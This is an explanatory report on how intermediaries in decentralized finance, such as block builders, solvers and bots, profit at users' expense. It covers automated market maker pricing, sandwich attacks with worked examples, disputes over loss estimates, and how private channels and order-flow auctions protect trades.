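# How executors exploit the users they serve: evidence from decentralized finance and its lessons for AI agents

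## How does a user's request become a trade, and who handles it on the way?

Decentralized finance (DeFi) is a set of financial services, mainly trading and lending, that run as programs on public blockchains rather than through banks and brokerages. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. They add new entries in batches called blocks, and an entry is practically impossible to change once added. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, stores programs as well as payments. These programs, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules, so people can swap one digital token for another without first depositing their money with an exchange.

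After a user signs a request to trade, it still passes through several middlemen, both firms and software, before the trade appears on the ledger. They control where the request goes, who can read it and which other trades happen just before it. Each is an executor, meaning a third party that carries out, routes or sequences a user's request. The user is the principal, the person the executors act for. Executors can often make money from a request at the principal's expense, partly because of how these exchanges set prices.

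### How a pool sets the price

Take a user who has 10 ETH (ether, Ethereum's own currency) and wants USDC, a token worth about one dollar. A stock exchange would match the user with somebody who had posted an offer to buy. Uniswap, a decentralized exchange on Ethereum, has no such list of offers. It is an automated market maker (AMM): a program that holds two tokens in a pool and sets their price by formula. The basic formula is

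x · y = k

where x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, and a trade has to leave their product k unchanged.

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC. Then k is 2,000,000,000 and the going price is 2,000 USDC per ETH. The user pays in 10 ETH, so x rises to 1,010. To keep the product constant, y must fall to 2,000,000,000 / 1,010, or about 1,980,198. The user receives the difference, 19,802 USDC. That works out at 1,980 per ETH, 1% below the going price, because the trade itself moved the price. A sale of 100 ETH into the same pool would fetch only 1,818 each, about 9% below. (The second version of Uniswap also charges 0.30%, which would bring the 10 ETH sale down to 19,743 USDC. The figures below leave the fee out.)

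The pool has no information about prices elsewhere. Its price changes only when somebody trades, and it stays near the market price because traders profit from closing any gap. The user's result therefore depends on what others traded just before. The same order that would return 19,802 USDC returns 19,723 if someone else sells 2 ETH into the pool first, and 19,606 if they sell 5 ETH.

The main protection against this is the limit price, the worst price the user's signature permits. Uniswap's *Swaps*, a documentation page, describes the usual form: the transaction carries a minimum output and a deadline, and if the pool cannot deliver the minimum in time, the whole trade fails and no tokens move. Apps usually calculate the minimum from a slippage tolerance, the gap between the quoted price and the limit price. Uniswap's *Pricing*, which covers the second version of the protocol, gives a default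 of 0.5%. For the 10 ETH sale, that sets a minimum of 19,703 USDC, so the trade succeeds if a 2 ETH sale executes first but fails if a 5 ETH sale does.

With a tolerance of zero, a trade would fail if the price moved even slightly against it while the transaction waited. The current Uniswap web app sets the tolerance between 0.5% and 5%, depending on network costs and trade size, unless the user enters another figure. At 5%, the user in the example has agreed to lose up to 990 USDC.

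### From signature to block

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) divides a trade into four stages. The user decides to trade, an application such as a wallet builds and signs the transaction, a submission channel passes it on, and a block producer orders it among other transactions.

The wallet has the most power because it fetches the quote, picks the pool and fills in the limit price before the user signs. Those who handle the transaction after that can't change the amount, the pool or the limit price without invalidating the signature. They can still decide whether and when the transaction gets into a block and which trades go ahead of it, and control over that order is worth money when the trade uses an AMM.

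The wallet usually also picks the submission channel. Canidio and Pahari (2025) point out in *Becoming Immutable* that some wallets, especially on phones, don't let the user change it, and that MetaMask, a popular wallet, sends Ethereum transactions through its own private service by default.

The oldest channel is the public mempool, where transactions wait to be added to a block. Computers on the network copy these transactions to one another, and anyone can read them. Searchers are traders, usually bots, that constantly monitor the mempool for chances to profit from pending transactions. They can see which token the user is selling, how much, and the limit price. They cannot change the user's transaction, but they can submit their own trades to run before or after it. Private channels instead send the transaction directly to one or more block builders. By 2024, private transactions took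 up more than half of Ethereum's block space, measured by the computation they used, according to Blocknative's *From Public To Private Transactions In Ethereum*.

A block builder is a firm that assembles transactions into a block and sets their order. It sees every transaction it receives, public or private, and can include, omit or reorder any of them. Builders bid against one another to have their block used. The bids go through a relay, an intermediary that checks the blocks and forwards the highest bid to the proposer. Every 12 seconds, the protocol picks a proposer at random from the validators, who have each deposited at least 32 ETH for the right to take part. The proposer chooses a block by its bid. Stouka, McMenamin and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of early guarantees to users about their transactions, that the proposer gets only a cryptographic commitment to the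 block and learns the contents after choosing.

Almost all Ethereum blocks are now produced this way, through an auction that runs on add-on software called MEV-Boost. *Proposer Mempool Omissions on Mainnet* (ethPandaOps, 2026) reports that relays delivered 92.9% of blocks between 13 January and 12 July 2026. It found no persistent pattern of proposers censoring transactions, and differences between builders mattered more than most differences between proposers. *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes an upgrade that would write the split between proposer and builder into Ethereum's own rules. Builders would still order transactions. The upgrade is due to reach a test network on 15 December, but *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives no date for the main network.

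A few firms build most blocks. In late 2022, no builder had more than 20% of the market. By September 2024, two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, together had 87.7% (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*).

The ledger records only the winning block, so it can't show how much difference the choice of builder makes to an ordinary user. To measure this, Canidio and Pahari obtained 15,097 candidate blocks from a relay, covering just under eight minutes on 3 December 2024, and simulated every one. About 21% of user transactions appeared in some candidate block but missed the winning one and had to wait, although none of the winning blocks was full. For half of the swaps, the choice of block hardly affected the price, with at least two-thirds of the simulated prices within 0.043% of that swap's average. But for 7% of swaps, at least a third of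 the simulated prices were more than 1% away from the average. The sample is small, eight minutes from a relay with about 5% of the market, and the exact percentages could easily be different on another day. Still, the simulations leave little doubt that one signed swap can have several prices, and that the user has no say in which of them becomes final.

### One path or many

The transactions described so far specify a method, such as trading a certain amount in a certain pool. A user can instead sign an intent, which states the outcome they will accept and leaves the method to someone else. *Intent-Based Architecture and Their Risks* (Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn, 2023), an essay on the website of the crypto investment firm Paradigm, describes an intent as a signed message that allows any computational path from a given state of the ledger, as long as it satisfies the user's constraints.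 A transaction is the special case in which only one path is allowed.

For the user with 10 ETH, the intent would read "take 10 ETH from my account if I receive at least 19,703 USDC." In practice, an executor called a solver fills the intent. It may use the pool from the example, split the sale across several pools, or match the user with someone who wants to trade the other way. *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (Chitra, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes marketplaces, run off the blockchain, where solvers compete for users' orders. The solver still has to get its own transaction into a block, and Zhang and colleagues note that solvers often send their transactions exclusively to builders they prefer. An intent therefore adds a solver before the builder, relay and proposer, who all remain involved.

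A user who signs a transaction doesn't know what state it will start from, because the builder determines that when it decides which transactions go first. So even an ordinary swap, with its single path, can end anywhere between the quote and the limit price or, with luck, above the quote. The slippage tolerance sets how much worse than the quote the result can be.

This fits the essay's main warning, that designers of intents should take more care over execution because intents leave executors more freedom than transactions do. Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn write that when MEV (the profit available to whoever can choose, insert or reorder transactions in a block) hurts users, the harm generally comes from the freedom that transactions leave executors, for example through slippage limits. In the worst case they picture, a signed intent disappears and later turns up as a transaction, with no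 indication of who made it or how.

They argue this without measuring it. The pool arithmetic supports them on price losses, because nobody can push a trade below its limit, so the tolerance caps the damage. The claim needs its qualifier "generally" because it covers other harms less well. With a tight limit, a trade that would have gone through at a bad price fails instead, which can also be costly. The delays that Canidio and Pahari found come from routing, whatever the limit price.

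Giving solvers this freedom can also help users, since a solver that can use any route may find a better one than the user's wallet would. The benefit to the user then depends on who keeps the surplus, the amount the user could receive beyond the limit price. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of links between AI and blockchains, defines a solver as faithful if its execution reaches a state that satisfies every constraint in the intent. This definition doesn't specify who keeps the surplus, so a solver that delivers 19,703 USDC when 19,800 was available and keeps the difference still meets it.

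### Where the idea of MEV comes from

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term MEV. The M stood for "miner", because miners then produced Ethereum's blocks and controlled the order of transactions in them. The paper documents bots that watched decentralized exchanges and outbid one another on transaction fees to get an earlier place in the block. To make the profits countable, Daian and colleagues looked only at single transactions that bundled several trades and made a profit in every token traded. These alone had earned the bots at least $6 million. In one case from November 2018, somebody had offered to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price, probably because of a programming error. A bot bought the token from another seller and sold it to the bidder in a single transaction, so it ran no risk of completing only half of the deal.

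Daian and colleagues argued that reordering transactions could harm the ledger as well as users. If reordering pays well enough, miners may earn more by rewriting recent blocks than by extending the chain, which would make the ledger unreliable.

Ethereum dropped mining in September 2022 and validators took over the ordering of transactions, so the M in MEV now stands for "maximal" instead of "miner". *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, defines MEV as the most that anyone can extract from producing a block, beyond the standard reward and fees, by including, excluding or reordering transactions. In theory validators should receive all of it, because they make the final decision about what goes into a block. In practice searchers find most of the opportunities and pay validators for a place in the block, giving up 90% or more of the revenue where competition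 is fierce.

Traders earn some MEV by doing useful things, such as keeping a pool's price near the market price or closing out loans when the collateral has lost too much value. Other kinds of MEV just take money from users. The best known is the sandwich attack, in which an attacker places one trade before the user's and one after it so that the user gets a worse price.

### Principals, executors and strangers

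Front-running means trading just ahead of another person's order to profit from it. In traditional markets, the classic front-runner is a broker with a privileged view of clients' orders, and regulated markets often forbid the practice. Daian and colleagues observed that a decentralized exchange has no broker, and the advantage goes instead to whoever happens to hold a good position in the infrastructure.

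Economists study the broker's case as a principal–agent problem, in which the "agent" is the executor. In the version that Ross (1973) called canonical, one party chooses an act on another's behalf, the payoff depends partly on chance, and each party pursues its own expected utility. The problem arises when the parties' interests differ, as they often do on Ethereum. One large builder in Canidio and Pahari's data, Rsync, belongs to a trading firm, and a bot apparently tied to Rsync competes with users for the same pools. Among user swaps that succeeded in some candidate blocks and failed in others, those trading in the same direction as this bot or its main rival were about 18% less likely to execute when a block also included the bots' trades.

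Conflicting interests would be manageable if the principal could see what the executor does and knows. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two problems that prevent this. The first is hidden action, in which the executor does something the principal cannot observe. The standard example is an employee's effort, which Holmstrom (1979) had already studied. The second is hidden information, in which the executor knows something relevant that the principal does not.

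A swap involves both hidden action and hidden information. The user cannot see whether a private channel passed the order to five builders or to one. MetaMask does not disclose its service's policy on this, and even with all their data Canidio and Pahari could not establish which wallet or service had handled a given transaction, because blocks don't record it. A solver may also follow prices on a dozen venues while the user sees a single quote. In *MEV explained*, Garimidi and Bonneau trace MEV itself to a similar information advantage, which block producers get from coordinating everyone's requests. Because token prices fluctuate anyway, the user can learn almost nothing about how the executor behaved from one poor result.

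DeFi is unusual in that the final price and the neighbouring trades are on a public ledger, so a researcher with data on thousands of trades can often detect a pattern that no single user could. The route an order took is much harder to recover.

The theory assumes that the principal picked the executor, which is true of only some executors here. Users choose a wallet, a solver network or the operator of an order-flow auction (a sale of the right to trade after a user's transaction, with part of the proceeds returned to the user), or at least accept the app's default. These executors have names and can lose customers, and some put up money that they forfeit if they break the rules. Searchers who read the public mempool have made no promise to anyone. Builders are harder to classify. A private channel may send them the order on the user's behalf, but they win blocks by paying the proposer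 the most, and treating users well helps them only to the extent that it brings in more orders.

Hiding an order may be enough to protect the user from a stranger, who has trouble trading against an order they can't see, but it does much less against a solver, which normally has to read the order to fill it. Protection from solvers depends on competition between them, penalties, or someone checking the results afterwards. Private channels mostly replace the risk from strangers with a risk from whoever handles the order. According to Heimbach and colleagues, the user of a private channel on Ethereum ends up trusting the builders, the user of an order-flow auction trusts the operator and its searchers, and the user of Base or Arbitrum, which are newer networks, trusts the one company that orders all of that network's transactions.

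An executor the user chose can still expose the user's transaction to strangers. Canidio and Pahari found 12 user transactions that only one builder had at first. After that builder lost two or three auctions in a row, the transactions appeared in the public mempool, where one of them seems to have been hit by a sandwich attack. Their data don't show how the transactions became public, but they suggest one plausible explanation is that a private service gave them to a single builder, then sent them to the public mempool when that builder kept losing.

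## How does a sandwich attack take money from a user?

A searcher sandwiches a user who is buying a token by buying the same token first, waiting for the user's purchase to push the price up further, and then selling. All three are ordinary trades with the pool, so the pool's formula is enough to work out who gains and who loses.

### One attack, step by step

The pool is the same as before, with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, and for now it charges no fee. This time the user spends 20,000 USDC to buy ETH. If nobody else trades first, the user gets 9.901 ETH, at about 2,020 USDC each. In the signed transaction, the user accepts up to 1% less, so the minimum is 9.802 ETH.

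The attacker has to decide how much to buy first. If the attacker spends *a* USDC, the user receives

2,000,000,000 × 20,000 / ((2,000,000 + *a*) × (2,020,000 + *a*)) ETH.

This falls to exactly 9.802 when *a* is about 10,126. If the attacker spends more than that, the user's trade fails and there is nothing to profit from. The three trades then go like this:

| Trade | Pays | Receives | Pool afterwards |
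|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys | 10,126 USDC | 5.037 ETH | 2,010,126 USDC and 994.963 ETH |
| User buys | 20,000 USDC | 9.802 ETH | 2,030,126 USDC and 985.161 ETH |
| Attacker sells | 5.037 ETH | 10,328 USDC | 2,019,798 USDC and 990.198 ETH |

The attacker ends up with 202 USDC more than at the start and no ETH. The user receives 0.099 ETH less than quoted. That ETH is still in the pool, and the attacker has in effect taken 202 USDC out in exchange for it.

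Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, derive a general formula for the attacker's gain when there are no fees:

gain = *v s* (*v* + *x*) / (*v s* + *x*)

Here *v* is the amount the user pays, *s* is the slippage tolerance and *x* is the pool's reserve of the token the user pays in. With *v* = 20,000, *s* = 1% and *x* = 2,000,000, the formula gives 201.98 USDC, which matches the table.

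Real pools charge a fee on each swap, so the attacker pays it twice. With a 0.3% fee, the user expects 9.872 ETH and accepts as little as 9.773 ETH. The attacker spends about 10,141 USDC on the front-run and gains about 140 USDC, roughly 60 USDC less than without the fee. That difference goes to the people who supplied the pool's tokens, so they profit from the attack too. The attacker also pays gas, Ethereum's charge for computation. In one attack from March 2026, gas for the attacker's two swaps cost $1.22. The same charge here would leave the attacker about 139 USDC.

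The pool fee protects small trades. If the user's trade doesn't move the price enough to cover the attacker's two fees, the attack loses money at any slippage tolerance. In this pool, the attack breaks even on a trade of about 6,030 USDC. In a pool ten times as large, it would break even at about 60,300 USDC, so nobody could profit from sandwiching the 20,000 USDC trade. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) also finds that attacks are far more profitable in thin pools, and suggests that this is why they are so common with newly created tokens.

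The attack works only if the trades execute in the right order, which attackers once couldn't guarantee. Bots set their transaction fees so that miners would probably place one trade before the user's and one after. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020), an early formal analysis, tested attacks on the live network and counted separately the attempts that failed or were spread over more than one block. Flashbots, the organization behind MEV-Boost, then introduced bundles, which are lists of transactions in a fixed order. A searcher can copy the user's transaction from the mempool, put it between two of their own and submit all three as a bundle. In public-mempool sandwiches on Ethereum, Heimbach and colleagues found a median of one transaction between the attacker's two trades.

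### The worst price the signature allows

*Price manipulation schemes* shows that, in nearly every case, the attacker profits most by spending exactly enough to push the user's price to the limit of the user's tolerance. The exception is when the tolerance is so loose that the attacker would reach the most profitable trade size before the limit.

So the limit price, which the user meant as a worst case, becomes the price the user actually gets. A well-planned attack never pushes the trade past that limit, so the trade still goes through. The attacker has simply picked the worst of all the outcomes the user signed for. The tolerance then largely determines how much the attack is worth. For the same 20,000 USDC trade in the pool with a 0.3% fee:

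| Slippage tolerance | Attacker's first purchase | User's loss, at 2,000 USDC per ETH | Attacker's gain before gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,007 USDC | 20 USDC | 14 USDC |
| 0.5% | 5,051 USDC | 99 USDC | 70 USDC |
| 1% | 10,141 USDC | 197 USDC | 140 USDC |
| 5% | 52,293 USDC | 987 USDC | 698 USDC |

A tighter slippage limit reduces how much an attacker can take, but it also makes the trade more likely to fail because of innocent price movements. The user still pays gas for a failed swap, about a quarter of the usual amount by Heimbach and Wattenhofer's estimate, and has to try again at a price that has probably got worse. The failure rate depends on the token. *Don't Let MEV Slip* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied 534,198 swaps made through Uniswap's own interface between January and August 2023. Fewer than 0.5% of swaps between USDC and ether failed on the ledger. For PEPE,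 a volatile joke token, the rate was nearly 10% at launch in April and about 3% in August.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer derived a rule for choosing the tolerance. The upper bound is 2*b*/*δ*, where *b* is the gas cost of one swap and *δ* is the value of the trade. Below this bound, an attack can't recover its gas cost. The lower bound is the tolerance below which the expected cost of failing and retrying exceeds the cost of being sandwiched. If the lower bound is smaller than the upper bound, the user should choose a tolerance just under the upper bound.

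A test of the rule on 120,000 blocks from January 2021 covered eight pools and assumed gas of $4 per swap. For trades of up to $10,000, there was always a slippage tolerance between the bounds, but for $100,000 trades there sometimes wasn't. Uniswap's fixed default of 0.5% was 160 times tighter than necessary for a $10 trade, but too loose for a $10,000 trade, which was open to attack at any tolerance above 0.08%.

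Cheap gas makes this harder. At the March 2026 figure of $1.22 for two swaps, the safe tolerance for a $10,000 trade drops to about 0.012%. In the busiest pool that Heimbach and Wattenhofer studied, the average price change from one block to the next was 0.018%, so a limit that tight would often fail. (Their upper bound ignores the pool fee, which gives the user somewhat more room in practice.)

Most people won't do this calculation, so the app's default matters a lot. In March 2023, Uniswap replaced its fixed 0.5% default with one that varied between 0.1% and 5%, depending on gas costs and trade size. *The Power of Default* (Chemaya, Liu and colleagues, 2024) inferred the tolerance for about 1.2 million Uniswap swaps made that month and compared them with swaps on SushiSwap, a similar exchange that kept the 0.5% default. It estimates that the change cut Uniswap traders' losses by about 55%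 overall, and by about 90% among those who accepted the default.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the data end two weeks after the change, and the period before it includes the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when trading costs rose sharply. The SushiSwap comparison should remove some of that distortion, but it uses only 19,111 swaps. The direction of the effect is much easier to believe because it follows from the arithmetic of the attack.

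### How much users lose

Most published figures come from EigenPhi, a service that tracks MEV on public ledgers. According to its data, Ethereum users lost about $60 million to sandwich attacks from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers paid most of this to block builders in fees and kept margins of about 5%.

Margins are thin because searchers bid against each other for the same trade. With a 5% margin, the attacker in the example would keep about 7 of the 140 USDC and pay out the rest, part of which reaches validators through the builders' bids. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) estimates that fees from attackers' closing trades fund about 9.6% of what builders pay validators. Most of the user's loss therefore goes to the firms and validators that produce the blocks, even when none of them planned the attack.

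Published accounts of the EigenPhi data differ on the number of attacks, with some giving 95,000 for the whole dataset and others 60,000 to 90,000 a month. The monthly figure is almost certainly right for Ethereum as a whole. Mizrach and Yoshida, also using EigenPhi's data, find more than one sandwich every two blocks, or over 3,600 a day. A total of 95,000 a year would be only 260 a day. It would also imply an average loss of about $630 per attack, several times the figure on EigenPhi's dashboard in March 2026. The 95,000 may be a sample. Because all these counts come from EigenPhi, the agreement between the monthly figure and Mizrach and Yoshida's count doesn't show that the service identifies attacks correctly.

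### Why the loss estimates mislead

In March 2026, EigenPhi's dashboard listed $4.749 million in profits and $1.404 million in costs for sandwich bots over the previous 30 days. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an article on Flashbots' forum, points out that these figures should have looked wrong immediately, because bots in a crowded market don't keep three-quarters of their revenue. Three attacks, with combined costs of $7.05, accounted for about 99% of the profits and 78% of users' losses.

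In one of the three, a user swapped $1.44 worth of ether for an obscure token called NSWP, and the dashboard recorded a loss of $1.79 million. The dashboard had missed the 90% fee that the token's contract took on every trade, so it credited the bot with tokens the bot no longer had and valued them at a price from a tiny, distorted market. The bot actually made $1.22 and spent $1.22 on gas.

The dashboard put the largest case at $2.36 million, but the two users involved lost at most $113 between them. A tiny swap had implied a price of about $5 billion for one token, and the dashboard used that price to value what the bot had left over. In the third case, the dashboard left out most of the bot's closing sale and recorded a profit of $545,000, when the bot had actually made 19 cents and some tokens that nobody was trading.

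Correcting these three cases reduces the average profit per attack from about $76 to under $1, and the average price impact on a sandwiched trade from about $98 to $22. The corrected totals also make more economic sense, because they show roughly $49,000 of profit on $1.4 million in costs, a margin of about 3%, which is close to the 5% in the earlier data.

Flashbots has an interest in making trading on Ethereum look safe, but the correction for that month is convincing because anyone can check these three transactions on the ledger, and no user can lose $1.79 million on a $1.44 trade. The correction doesn't show how much of the earlier $60 million came from similar errors. The corrected losses are about $16 million a year, and the difference could reflect fewer attacks, better accounting or both.

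A low average can also mislead, because the losses may fall on a small share of trading volume. The article puts the corrected losses at 0.37 basis points of volume on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges, or 37 cents per $10,000, but it also reports that 95% of that volume already avoids the public mempool. If all the losses fell on the remaining 5%, they would come to about $7.40 per $10,000.

Even with perfect prices, an estimate of "the cost of sandwich attacks" depends on whether it measures users' losses, attackers' gains before expenses, or attackers' net profits. In the worked example with a 0.3% fee, the user loses about 197 USDC, and the attacker gains 140 before gas but keeps perhaps 7 after paying the builder. An estimate based on bots' net profits would miss almost all of the harm. Losses are also uneven, which an average doesn't show. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found a mean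 loss of $137 and a median of $27 among 2,932 sandwiches on private transactions in late 2024.

Most detection programs count it as an attack when one address buys, somebody else buys, and the first address sells. On a busy exchange, this can happen by chance. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) examined this pattern on layer-2 networks, which process transactions separately and then record them on Ethereum. Bots there generally can't read pending trades. The median supposed attack lost money after the bot's own trading costs, and the paper concludes that most of the patterns weren't real attacks. The same rule is more reliable in Ethereum's public mempool, where attackers can see their targets and fix the order of trades, but using it still means inferring intent from that order.

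Adams and colleagues, some of whom worked for Uniswap's developer, propose a measure that doesn't depend on recognizing any particular attack. They repeatedly shuffle all the trades in a block and compare the user's actual price with the average across the shuffled orders. In the worked example without fees, the three trades have six possible orders, and the user's average price is about 2,020 USDC per ETH. The actual price was 2,040, so the measure correctly shows a loss of about 1%. It also doesn't require a dollar price for obscure tokens, because it expresses the loss as a share of the user's trade.

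The measure also counts back-runs, even when the trade after the user's only returns the pool to the market price. Adams and colleagues think this is reasonable because such trades cost the pool's suppliers money, and users then pay for that loss through higher pool fees. Their other method uses a rule of thumb to divide slippage into an adversarial part and an innocent part, caused by other people who happened to trade first. A trade counts as adversarial if it was sent privately and was in one of the two transactions directly before the user's. For swaps between USDC and ether, each additional million dollars of trade size was associated with about 14 basis points more slippage, most of it adversarial. Slippage averaged about $1 on trades between $1,000 and $100,000, and $308 on larger ones.

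### How the dominant bot lost $7.5 million

*Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026) cites Cointelegraph research that links a single bot, jaredfromsubway.eth, to roughly 70% of sandwich attacks on Ethereum from November 2024 to October 2025. The bot had been active since early 2023, and nobody has publicly identified its operator. It targeted even very small trades. *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (The Block, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the bot committed more than $1.14 million to front-run a trade worth a few dollars by Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder.

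A month later, an attacker exploited this behavior. *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, a report by the security firm Blockaid, describes how the attacker created 66 fake tokens that imitated well-known ones, and pools where trading them appeared profitable. To trade, the bot had to give the attacker's contracts approvals, which are permissions to move a set amount of its real tokens. The early trades were profitable. In one, the bot put in about 0.602 WETH (a token version of ether) and got back 0.603.

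The fake tokens had a hidden switch, as BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) explains. In the early trades they used up the bot's approval, as a normal token of this kind would. Later they left the approval open while paying the bot a small profit. The bot never checked whether its approvals had been used and never cancelled the leftovers. On 20 June 2026 the attacker used all the leftover approvals in one transaction and took 1,474.58 WETH and about $4.9 million in dollar tokens.

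Much like a user who sets a loose slippage tolerance, the bot signed permissions that allowed far more than the intended trade, and the attacker used them in full. BlockSec puts the total loss at about $15 million, but half of that rests on a claim attributed to the bot's operator. The Block traced the claim to a social media account that probably belongs to an impersonator, and found no security firm that had confirmed a loss of more than about $7.5 million.

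## Do private channels and order-flow auctions protect the user?

Private channels, often called private RPCs, hide a trade from searchers who watch the public mempool, but the channel's operator and the builders can still read it. Heimbach and colleagues find that the share of Ethereum swaps visible in the public mempool fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% in mid-2026.

Many of these channels still show all or part of the trade to searchers, who bid in an order-flow auction to trade just after the user.

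### How the auction works

The pool in the earlier example holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC and charges no fee. The user spends 20,000 USDC and gets 9.901 ETH. This raises the pool's price to about 2,040 USDC per ETH, while ETH still trades at 2,000 elsewhere. A searcher can buy 9.901 ETH elsewhere for 19,802 USDC, sell it to the pool for 20,000, and make 198. This is a back-run, and it takes nothing from the user because the user's trade has already executed.

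Searchers bid for the chance to make this 198 USDC. The usual rule gives 90% of the winning bid to the user and 10% to the builder or validator. Because the refund is a share of the bid, and not of the searcher's profit, it depends on competition:

| Winning bid | Refund to user | To builder or validator | Searcher keeps, before gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 USDC | 45 USDC | 5 USDC | 148 USDC |
| 190 USDC | 171 USDC | 19 USDC | 8 USDC |

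With strong competition, the user recovers most of the 198 USDC lost by moving the price. In the sandwich from the previous section, the same user lost about 198 USDC more. Real refunds are usually much smaller than this. With a 0.3% pool fee, the back-run earns at most about 142 USDC, and many trades leave no price gap worth closing.

The auction begins when the wallet sends the signed transaction to the operator. The operator shows searchers some or all of the transaction's contents but withholds the signature, so they can't get the transaction into a block on their own and avoid paying the refund. Interested searchers reply with a bundle of the user's transaction, their own back-run and a bid. The operator adds the signature and forwards the bundle to builders.

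Operators refuse bundles that would harm the user. Blink's *Bid on Transactions* requires the user's transaction to come first in the bundle. Flashbots simulates every bundle in its auction, MEV-Share, and accepts only back-runs. Under the rules in MEV Blocker's *Order flow auction*, the winner among the remaining bundles is the one with the highest refund to the user, even if another would pay the validator more.

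These checks apply only to bundles that searchers submit to the auction. A searcher who has seen the trade can still send a purchase separately as an ordinary private transaction and hope it lands first. How well the auction protects the user therefore depends heavily on what it reveals to searchers.

### How much the searchers see

MEV-Share gives searchers hints about each transaction. By default, they get its identifier and, for trades on several large exchanges, learn that it is a swap and which pool it uses, but not its size or direction. The user can restrict the hints to the identifier alone, or reveal nearly everything, including the data field that holds the amount and the limit price. Flashbots' *MEV Refunds* warns that the most private setting will very likely reduce the refund. The setting for the largest refund gives searchers enough information to plan a sandwich.

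MEV Blocker reveals more about each trade, and by default anyone can connect. It relies on decoys, mixing real transactions with AI-generated fake ones. A searcher who buys ahead of a fake trade is left holding tokens, with no user trade to push up the price. MEV Blocker also removes the slippage tolerance from swaps and hides a trade from searchers if a back-run is unlikely. Apps can choose to send their trades only to a curated group of searchers.

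Blink shows the whole transaction except the signature to what Blink's *MEV* calls its "trusted searcher network". Vinyas and Janicot (2025), in *Private MEV Protection RPCs*, criticize the company for not disclosing how it selects these searchers. An approved searcher has all the information needed to size a sandwich attack, so the user depends on searchers behaving well and on Blink removing any that don't.

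| Auction | What searchers see | Who can connect | What has to hold for the user to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEV-Share | By default, the pool and the fact of a swap | Anyone | The hints reveal too little to plan an attack |
| MEV Blocker | Most of the trade, among decoys | Anyone, or a curated group | Searchers can't tell real trades from fake ones |
| Blink | The full unsigned trade | Approved searchers | The approved searchers don't abuse it |

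Vinyas and Janicot compared the auctions by sending 273 identical transactions through each of them in December 2024 and January 2025. They included a fourth auction, Merkle, which worked much like Blink and has since merged with it. MEV Blocker's back-runs were worth the most, 0.0035 ETH on average, against 0.0017 for Blink. MEV Blocker paid the user a refund. Users of Blink and Merkle received nothing, because those auctions refund only senders who have registered for an access key and otherwise keep the money.

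Both authors worked for CoW DAO, which was then behind MEV Blocker, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. The sample is also thin, because only about 30 of the 120 swaps in each comparison produced any back-run. The paper also gives two different average refunds for Flashbots, 0.00088 and 0.0016 ETH. The finding that most trades earn no refund seems solid. None of the swaps between ether and USDC earned one, because those pools are so deep that an ordinary trade barely moves the price. According to SMG (2026), which bought MEV Blocker in January, the service had by then refunded 6,177 ETH to more than 4.5 million users. That averages less than 0.0014 ETH each, or under $3 at the price in the example.

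### Attacks on protected trades

Heimbach and colleagues looked for sandwich attacks on trades that were supposed to be protected. They covered six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026, though Monad's data begin at its launch in November 2025. They had to separate private trades from public ones only on Ethereum, because the other chains apply their protections to everyone. Base and Arbitrum each send all transactions to a private queue run by one company. Solana and Monad forward them to the next few block producers. Tron has a public mempool but orders transactions by arrival time, so nobody can pay to jump ahead.

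They counted attacks using three rules:

1. **Structure.** An account trades in a pool and then reverses the trade, selling within 1% of the amount it bought. At least one other account trades in the same direction as the first leg in between. The two legs can be up to five blocks apart. The rule for Solana is somewhat looser because attackers there often sell in several steps.
2. **One role.** A transaction can't be the victim in one sandwich and part of the attack in another, and a trade can't serve as both a front-run and a back-run.
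3. **Persistence.** A bot counts only if it carried out at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60% of them made a profit before fees, and they account for at least 25% of its swaps. On Ethereum, at least 66% of its sandwiches must also have had only private victims.

The third rule deals with the false positives from the previous section, because chance patterns make up only a small part of an ordinary trading bot's activity.

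| Blockchain | Attacks | Bots | Profitable before fees | Profit before fees | Profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28,042,725 | 8,631 | 88.0% | $383.4 million | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | 95.4% | $901,069 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | 91.9% | $622,358 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | 97.2% | $3,031 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Monad | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |

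The Solana total is sensitive to the persistence rule. It rises to 34.9 million if sandwiches must make up at least 10% of a bot's swaps, and falls to 18.0 million if they must make up at least 50%. The Ethereum total is the same at any threshold from 25% to 60%.

Private submission looks well worth using on Ethereum. With the same kind of filter, Heimbach and colleagues count 1,786,785 sandwiches on public trades over the three years, 58 for every one on a private trade, even though private trades made up the large majority by the end. The private count is probably too low, because it leaves out bots that mainly attack public trades but sometimes hit private ones. Dropping the 66% requirement would raise the number of bots from 7 to 31, but the undercount would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

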